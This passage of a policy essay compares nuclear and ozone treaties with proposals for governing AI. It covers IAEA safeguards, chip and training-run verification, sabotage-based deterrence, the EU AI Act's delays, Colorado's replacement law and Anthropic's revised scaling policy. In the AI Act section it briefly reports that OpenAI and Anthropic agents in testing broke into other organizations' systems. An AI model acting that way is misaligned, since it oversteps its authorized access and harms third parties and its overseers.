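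The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version that left only the Americans knowing how to make a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The Baruch Plan is probably the closest a government has come to proposing something like Bostrom's singleton, though it covered only one technology.

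### The bargain of 1968

Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by the end of 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons, provided they did not help others get them and negotiated in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. In return they could have civilian nuclear technology. The treaty did not try to put nuclear technology under common ownership.

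Article III lets members export nuclear material and processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA can inspect the material. A country that wanted to buy a reactor therefore had a commercial reason to accept inspectors. But any member can leave the treaty with three months' notice.

The bargain is openly unequal, and states without the bomb have complained about it since it was made. Many accepted it because they did not want a bomb as long as their neighbours went without one. Others accepted it because a powerful ally protected them. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which also depended on it, to stop secret work on nuclear weapons.

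### How inspectors count nuclear material

The IAEA's basic method is bookkeeping. Inspectors take the amount of nuclear material at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should have 510 kg. If the inspectors find 507 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

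The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. If a plant's records show 3 kg more than inspectors measure, the gap is below that threshold and could be a measurement error. But errors grow with the amount of plutonium a plant handles. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and tamper-proof seals, and check items at random.

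All of this works only for material a state has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites, and outsiders learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997, many states have accepted an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take swabs, which can pick up tiny traces of enriched uranium.

### Nine nuclear powers

President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are now nine. Geo.tv's *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists them as Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which together had 12,241 warheads in January 2025. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

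The treaty deserves only part of the credit. Kennedy's number was a warning about what might happen, and American protection and pressure would have stopped some countries without a treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, which led exporters to tighten their rules. Still, inspections let each country check on its neighbours, which a promise of American protection could not have done.

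North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors found from samples taken at its plutonium plant that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. But other governments could not agree on a penalty large enough to change its mind. A deal in 1994 froze the plant for eight years. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

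### Iran and the end of New START

In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium, enriched to at most 3.67%, in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to these limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, which is most of the way to the roughly 90% normally used in bombs.

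Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and the inspectors could no longer verify where the 440 kg was. European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions in September, and Iran declared the agreement over in October. A year later, Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, described a frozen war, with the two sides running rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz.

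Inspection worked well while the deal lasted, and the deal ended because a new American president thought he could get better terms. Its failure is therefore poor evidence for Hammond's view that governments fail because they cannot keep up technically.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), each country could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, so both countries had to rely mostly on their own intelligence. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

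The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members met for four weeks that spring to review it and, for the third review conference in a row, failed to agree on a final document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned attacks on inspected sites in Iran. By then, negotiators had also cut a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, Geo.tv reports.

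The conference's president called a third failure disastrous. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, took the narrower view that the meeting had deadlocked over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. The treaty still binds its members regardless of the outcome of their conferences.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump wants China in any new agreement. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* attributes China's reluctance to its smaller arsenal. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000.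 A freeze at today's numbers would leave China with about an eighth of either rival's arsenal, and a common limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China build many more. As in 1946, an agreement has to set the relative positions of states that start out unequal.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up to the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and destroy part of it. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, before anyone had firmly established that CFCs had caused that loss.

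The original treaty froze CFC use at its 1986 level and required members to halve it by the end of the century. Members soon decided this was too slow. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and poorer countries had until 2010. A two-thirds majority can speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds every member, including those who voted against it. Few treaties allow this, and it let members respond to new science without waiting for each parliament to ratify an amendment.

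Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty and had to stop importing those countries' refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. South Korea, which exported many such goods, would have lost customers by staying out, and joined in 1992. The treaty also took effect only once at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so no country would be bound alone.

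China and India refused to join at first. They used few CFCs per person but expected to need many more refrigerators, and they objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since paid out more than $4 billion.

Industry's change of position also mattered. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, fought restrictions for a decade, then accepted international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making the chemicals. It expected American regulation anyway and preferred a rule that also bound its foreign rivals. It could also hope to sell substitutes at a higher price.

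Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

### The hidden CFC-11

By 2010 reported production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, was close to zero. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking it for decades, but the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 25% and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

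Several clues pointed to East Asia. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the new source was in the north. At a monitoring station in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also contained other industrial gases typical of the region. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined weather models with measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island, where CFC-11 rose sharply when the wind blew from certain directions. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

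Meanwhile, campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using the gas in foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories, shut down illegal producers and tightened its monitoring. By 2019, global emissions of the gas had returned to about their average for 2008 to 2012.

It took about six years to find and trace the violation, which is slow. But the scientists did not need permission to enter a factory or even the country, because the emissions blew out to sea. Foam makers could also switch to a legal chemical at a modest cost, so the government could enforce the rule without destroying an industry.

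### Why joining can become the better choice

A simple model with invented numbers helps to explain why the ozone treaty was easier. Suppose two equal states are each deciding whether to regulate a dangerous technology. A state that regulates gives up 4 units of benefit but makes the world safer, which is worth 3 units to each state. If both regulate, each gains 6 and gives up 4, leaving it 2 better off. If only one regulates, it gains 3 and gives up 4, leaving it 1 worse off, while its rival gains 3 and gives up nothing.

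| What a state gets | Rival regulates: state regulates | Rival regulates: state stays out | Rival stays out: state regulates | Rival stays out: state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Trade penalty of 2, imposed by the rival if it regulates | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Trade penalty of 2, imposed by a large group of existing members | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Cheap substitute, so regulating costs 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

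Without a treaty, each state does better by not regulating, whatever its rival does. Neither regulates, so each gets a payoff of 0 instead of the 2 it would have got if both had regulated.

A trade penalty changes this only if somebody imposes it. With just two states, it makes regulating worthwhile once the rival has regulated, but neither wants to go first. If many other countries are already members and refuse to trade with outsiders, regulating is better in both cases. The Montreal Protocol's minimum number of ratifications helped to create such a group. (Trade penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, which the table ignores.)

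A cheap substitute gives states a reason to regulate even without a penalty, because a state that regulates alone gains 1. Money from a fund has the same effect. If regulation costs a poor country 4 units and the other members pay 2 of them, the country's choices look like those in the last row.

A state might also join and secretly cheat. If its rival complies, the state gets 3 if it cheats unnoticed, 1 if it is caught and penalized, and 2 if it complies. It therefore does better on average by cheating unless the chance of being caught is at least one half. Raising the penalty from 2 to 10 would lower the chance needed to deter cheating to just over one in ten, so harsh penalties can make up for weak inspection.

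The United States was arguably in the last row from the start. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer. The law professor Cass Sunstein discusses these figures in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) and points out that even acting alone would have brought benefits of over $1.3 trillion. So the ozone treaty does not show that rivals can agree to give up something they badly want.

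Substitutes and penalties did less to support the nuclear treaties than the ozone agreement. Japan had a fairly good substitute for a bomb in American protection, but North Korea had nothing comparable. No group of outside countries can penalize the United States or Russia for building more warheads. Each can only threaten to build more of its own if the other does. That threat held the New START limits in place for fifteen years, but it gave neither side a reason to renew them once relations had collapsed.

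### What an AI treaty would count

An agreement on AI would need something for inspectors to count, as they count plutonium. The main candidates are advanced chips, the data centres that house them, and training runs (the long computations that produce a new model).

Data centres are the easiest to see because large ones need so much electricity and cooling that satellites can detect them, though satellites cannot show what the computers inside are doing. Chips are easier to count than one might expect because very few companies make them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He thinks a useful registry could start with reports from only six companies.

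Auditors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of a data centre's chips had gone missing, a check of 500 would have a 99% chance of finding at least one gap. Auditors could also send a chip a coded message and time the reply, which would help to show where the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds came from at most 1,500 km away.

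Training runs are harder to see, because a chip looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company can keep its methods secret. Companies care a lot about secrecy. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets.

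*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI systems might eventually carry out inspections, examining a developer's code on site and reporting only whether the developer was keeping to its limits. The paper calls this idea speculative. Each government would also have to trust that its rival had not tampered with the inspecting AI.

### When training gets cheaper

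A bomb needs roughly as much plutonium as it did in 1970, but developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months.

Belfield's domestic rules would apply to training runs above about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ in a hundred days, so finishing a run of that size in that time would take about 29,000 chips. If the computing needed to train the same model kept halving every eight months, after four years it would be one sixty-fourth as much, or about 450 chips. A company could fit those into an ordinary building that would not stand out in satellite images.

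A treaty could lower its threshold each year, but inspectors would then have to watch more and more companies. If the threshold stayed the same, the treaty would cover only the largest new models, while anyone with a few hundred chips could obtain last year's dangerous abilities. Developers might also spread one training run across many small sites. Belfield acknowledges that big gains in efficiency or distributed training would make his proposals much less attractive.

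Neither counting training runs nor requiring licenses for models would limit how many copies of a model a company runs. A treaty for Hanson's scenario would therefore have to limit the total number of chips in use.

### Chips as a trade penalty

Belfield's plan has four parts. States would first regulate large training runs at home, with risk assessments beforehand, audits of data centres and tests before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would then write common standards, check that members followed them and help to spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large numbers of advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The United States and its allies might also carry out the largest training runs in a joint project with companies.

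The chip agreement copies Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is the trade penalty in the third row of the table. The penalty should hurt more than a one-off ban on equipment, because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile. Belfield also expects members to act against any state that tried to attract developers with lax rules, the way tax havens attract companies.

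The threat of losing access to chips would probably work on countries that import them, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It would have much less effect on China, because American export controls already keep many advanced chips from China and it is building its own industry. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely to exclude China than include it. He argues that his agreement would at least reward China for accepting inspection by letting it regain access to chips. But China might reasonably ask, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, why it should open its facilities to a body run by its rival's allies.

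There is also nobody to penalize the United States, which controls much of the chip supply, so the plan depends on successive American governments supporting it. Chesterman gives a discouraging example. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended its export controls to the trained files of some advanced models. The Trump administration kept controls on chips but declined to enforce the rule on trained files and moved to rescind it.

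Low costs also made the ozone treaty easy, since replacing CFCs added only a little to the price of a refrigerator. Regulating AI would be much more expensive, at least in the economic part of the scenario, where an employer that gives up a $2 machine for a $15 human pays more than seven times as much. In the model, if regulating cost 5.5 units instead of 4, two states that both regulated would still be half a unit better off than if neither did. But each would gain 2.5 by staying out, so a trade penalty of 2 would no longer be enough to keep it in. Safety testing is a more promising subject for a treaty, because testing a model costs far less than doing without it. If customers also prefer tested models, a state might gain by requiring tests even when its rivals do not.

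### Sabotage as a penalty

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary agreements to halt AI development would work. They argue that armed forces want the dangerous abilities a halt would forbid, and that a treaty nobody can verify would be ineffective because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would carry on itself. In their view, a joint international project, which they compare to the Baruch Plan, has attracted less interest from policymakers.

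They rely instead on a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to win lasting dominance with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and hidden interference, then through open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, missile strikes on data centres. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and harder to defend. They also propose that governments keep advanced chips from terrorists and small hostile states by licensing every sale, tracking the chips like enriched uranium and verifying their disposal.

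Sabotage avoids the difficulty in the second row of the table, because a state can attack a rival's project without joining an agreement. The penalty could also be far larger than lost trade. But the attacker has to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, and to notice a run in which the decisive advance was a better method rather than more chips. A mistake could start a war. The plan therefore calls for inspections and agreed steps of escalation, so it needs much of the verification that a treaty would.

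Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a model of covert sabotage, so Iran's nuclear programme is a partial test of their idea. The worm delayed Iran but did not stop it. The bombing of June 2025 did far more damage, and afterwards inspectors could not account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium. An attack on data centres might likewise push the next AI project somewhere harder to find. But Iran is much weaker than the states that attacked it, and two equally powerful states might be more cautious.

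Even if this deterrence worked perfectly, it would not prevent Hanson's scenario, because it is aimed at attempts to dominate the world. Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare data centres that only run consumer services. Several powers could deter one another for decades while companies in all of them replaced their workers with copies.

### Many rules, few obligations

Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey that had already found 47 designs for world AI institutions. But governments have adopted mostly advice and statements of principle. Chesterman quotes a 2024 UN count in which only seven countries were party to all seven of the leading international initiatives, and about a hundred were party to none. He writes that when governments discussed AI at a UN summit that year, there was no appetite for anything ambitious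 and almost no money. The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 also commits them only to talk.

Chesterman and Natorski disagree somewhat about who holds power. Natorski finds that states still make the decisions in international bodies, even when companies and campaigners take part. Chesterman agrees that states keep formidable powers, but stresses that a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. Both can be right, because a government may control the wording of a treaty and still know too little about what it is regulating. In the text from the 2024 summit, governments committed to making their digital laws respect human rights, but only called on technology companies to respect those rights.

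Belfield also argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, and that the IAEA grew out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He acknowledges that the ozone treaty is an exception. The nuclear example also shows that change can come slowly after a crisis. The Baruch Plan was proposed within a year of Hiroshima and failed. The IAEA opened twelve years after the bombing, and according to Belfield, it took about thirteen more years to agree on its standard terms for inspections.

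## AI rules delayed or weakened: the EU, Colorado and company pledges

The European Union and Colorado both passed broad AI laws in 2024 without waiting for a crisis. By the summer of 2026, the EU had postponed the part of its law that affects the most companies, and Colorado had replaced its law before it took effect. Anthropic had also dropped a promise to stop training models if it could not make them safe enough. But the EU kept its rules for developers of the most capable models on schedule, and it has begun to use them.

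### How the EU's AI Act sorts risks

The AI Act regulates most AI according to its use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. A larger group counts as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, along with AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company that sells a high-risk system must assess its risks, check its data for bias, keep records and make sure a human can oversee it. Chatbots and image generators mostly have to make clear that a machine is involved. The Act adds no new duties for spam filters.

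General-purpose models have separate rules because the same model can do tasks as different as screening job applicants and writing software. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, use outside experts to test the models, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, published in April 2021 before ChatGPT existed, had no chapter on general-purpose models.

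### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but that November its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay. The European Parliament and national governments reached a deal in May 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have started. It moved the start dates to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

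The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities in time, and starting anyway would have made compliance much more expensive. The missing standards were a problem because the Act requires a hiring program to be accurate, for example, but leaves the method of measuring accuracy to the standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies, while a company without one has to guess and risks a fine if it is wrong. But governments caused part of the problem by missing their own deadlines.

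For some systems, the delay will last beyond the new deadlines. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A medical device maker could launch a product in July 2028 and sell it for years. Developers who often need to redesign their software would benefit less.

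The amending law also weakened some duties permanently. Companies used to have to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The law also moved machinery containing AI to a separate set of safety rules, which should include similar requirements by August 2028.

The same law added to the Act a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make manipulated sexual images or child abuse material. The ban includes general systems whose developers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent such output. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had not contained the ban. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material made with its Grok tool appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting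 AI models under the microscope* (2026). Legislators added the ban within months of the scandal, while postponing rules that the Commission had first proposed in 2021.

### The rules the EU kept

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and order corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

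The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the heading was "Simple request for information". However, the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then.

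In October, news outlets reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some thought it covered only models already on the market, while the agents had been in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If a court disagreed with the official, the Act would have a gap like the testing exemption that let thalidomide into the United States.

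The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She described a formal investigation as a possible next step, so the "investigation" reported in October probably still consisted of questions to the companies.

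This partly supports Hammond's prediction that regulators will fail because they lack staff and information. The Commission has the legal powers and ample reason to use them, but it is still finding out what happened. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office also prefers to start with technical discussions rather than penalties. Britain's first factory inspectors also started cautiously and improved with experience, but they oversaw cotton mills, which changed much more slowly than AI models do.

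### Colorado's law before and after

Colorado's 2024 act tried to prevent AI from discriminating when companies use it for important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed its start from February to June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in court, and on 27 April a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

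The table compares the duties in two Colorado General Assembly bills, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). For the 2026 bill, it uses the text that reached the House.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and users of the system must take reasonable care | No new duty, though existing discrimination law applies |
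| Checks by the company using the system | Risk programme, impact assessment and annual review | Records kept for at least three years |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Information for the person affected | Notice that AI is helping to make the decision | Notice, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Challenging a decision | Correction of data, and human review if technically feasible | Correction of data, and meaningful human review |
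| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must first allow 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed |

The replacement gives people about as much help in challenging a decision as the old act did. It also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The main protection lost is the duty to look for discrimination.

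Suppose a bank's software rejects 30% of applicants from one group and 20% of equally qualified applicants from another. The 2024 act would have required the bank to assess the software for such differences and report any discrimination it found. The replacement lets a rejected applicant learn why the software turned her down and ask a person to reconsider. But she cannot see the other applications, so she cannot tell that her group is rejected more often. The bank's records might show the difference, but someone would need a reason to ask for them.

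Design problems explain some of the opposition to the 2024 act. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, and Colorado General Assembly (2024) defined this to include any content or recommendation that a company used as a basis for deciding. A small business that asked a chatbot to summarize job applications could easily have come under the act. Legislators could have fixed this by narrowing the definition and keeping the duty of care for companies that let software rank or reject people, but they removed the duty as well.

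### Congress and the states

Colorado's decisions would matter little if Congress overrode state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who proposed removing it, argued that Congress should not block state protections, especially for children, before passing its own. Senators opposed pre-emption less strongly than the vote suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had promoted the moratorium, also voted to remove it once he was going to lose.

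In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states, and it criticized Colorado's discrimination rule by name. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration still had to persuade judges or Congress to do that.

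By mid-November 2026, federal law still had not replaced the state rules. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) described American AI regulation as a patchwork of state laws and industry-specific rules. The next Congress may want stricter rules, but as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The president also cannot get a law replacing state rules through a Congress that opposes it. This deadlock leaves states free to regulate for now, although companies can still challenge state laws in court, as xAI did.

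### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

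Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The new policy similarly argued that if careful developers paused, careless ones would determine how fast AI advances. Instead of the old commitment, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Chris Painter of METR, an organization that tests AI models, had read a draft and told *Time* that the change was understandable but showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

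The new policy keeps the promise mainly for cases where stopping would hurt the developer least. A developer that is two years ahead can stop for six months and still be ahead, while one with a close rival could lose its customers. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These changes fit Bostrom's prediction about competition better than anything that happened to the EU's law. No regulator held the two companies to their promises, and the prospect of falling behind rivals was enough to make them change their policies.

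### The case for waiting

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks governments should usually wait for a problem to take shape before they regulate it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in September 2025, he argued that early rules are hard to undo because later laws, agencies and businesses build on them. If lawmakers guess wrong, they might cause the outcome they fear. For example, strict rules for powerful models could eliminate freely available ones and leave a few enormous companies in control. That prospect worries Ball more than a rogue AI does. He also expects professions such as therapists and screenwriters to use AI regulation to protect their jobs.

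Ball supports some immediate measures, including requirements to disclose safety practices and protect whistleblowers, because these would help in almost any future, and action on biological and cyber threats where specific technical solutions exist. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. In 2025, after new models that could reason through problems had impressed him, he supported its narrower successor, SB 53.

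David Collingridge described the difficulty with waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), as the second half of a dilemma now named after him. When a technology is new, a government could change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and changing it is expensive, as it was with hens' cages. Collingridge advised choosing policies and technologies that are easy to correct later, so that a wrong guess does less damage.

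In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used the dilemma to explain why his company had changed its position. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take, so he wrote that detailed rules written then could have missed the largest ones. He said this had happened with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work. The company therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety tests and report incidents, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

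By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for binding rules. His main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find weaknesses in software had alarmed security experts. He proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his plan, the government could block a model that failed. The plan is close to licensing, though it would cover only those four risks.

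Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a law, because it can afford the tests and the law would also bind its rivals. DuPont had a similar interest in the ozone treaty. That interest does not make the proposal wrong. The proposal also fits the company's decision in February, since a developer that would lose too much by stopping alone has good reason to want a government that can stop everyone.

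Ball and Amodei would both begin with disclosure and add stricter rules as the risks become clearer, so they disagree less than their reputations suggest. It is unclear whether legislatures can move quickly enough at that point. Amodei worried that even the early steps governments were taking in 2026 were at least a year behind the technology.

### Bad design or no visible victims?

Ball's argument explains part of what happened to the two laws. The EU wrote its high-risk rules before it had the standards needed to apply them, and Colorado's definition was too broad. Legislators wrote the EU's chapter on general-purpose models after seeing what ChatGPT could do, and that chapter took effect on time.

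But European legislators may have been readier to impose costs on foreign companies than on European ones, which would also explain this pattern. The high-risk rules would have cost thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers money, while the rules for the most capable models affect a few developers, most of them American. The companies that asked for a pause in 2025 wanted it to cover general-purpose models too, but they got it only for the high-risk rules.

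Visible harm also made a difference. The people in the manipulated images could show journalists what the software had done to them, and a new ban followed within months. Someone who loses a job because of a biased program usually does not know it, though such cases can become public. More than 20,000 Dutch parents had to fight false accusations of childcare benefit fraud after the tax authority used an algorithm to help choose whom to check. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the Commission proposed the AI Act three months later. By 2026 the scandal was five years old and had happened in one country, and it did not prevent the delay.

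So the rules' bad design gave legislators a respectable reason to cut them, and the lack of recent, identifiable victims made the cuts politically safe. Amodei's approach has the same weakness if governments wait for obvious harm. They may then act on fake images and cyberattacks but not on a gradual fall in wages, which neither the EU's law nor Colorado's would prevent.

The EU's next deadline, 2 December 2027, will help show whether the high-risk duties were delayed mainly because standards were missing or because of the cost to European companies. If missing standards were the main problem, the duties should start on that date if the standards are ready by then. The Commission originally wanted to link the start to the standards, but the final law fixes the date, so another delay would need another vote. If legislators vote for another delay when the standards already exist, cost will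 be the more likely reason.

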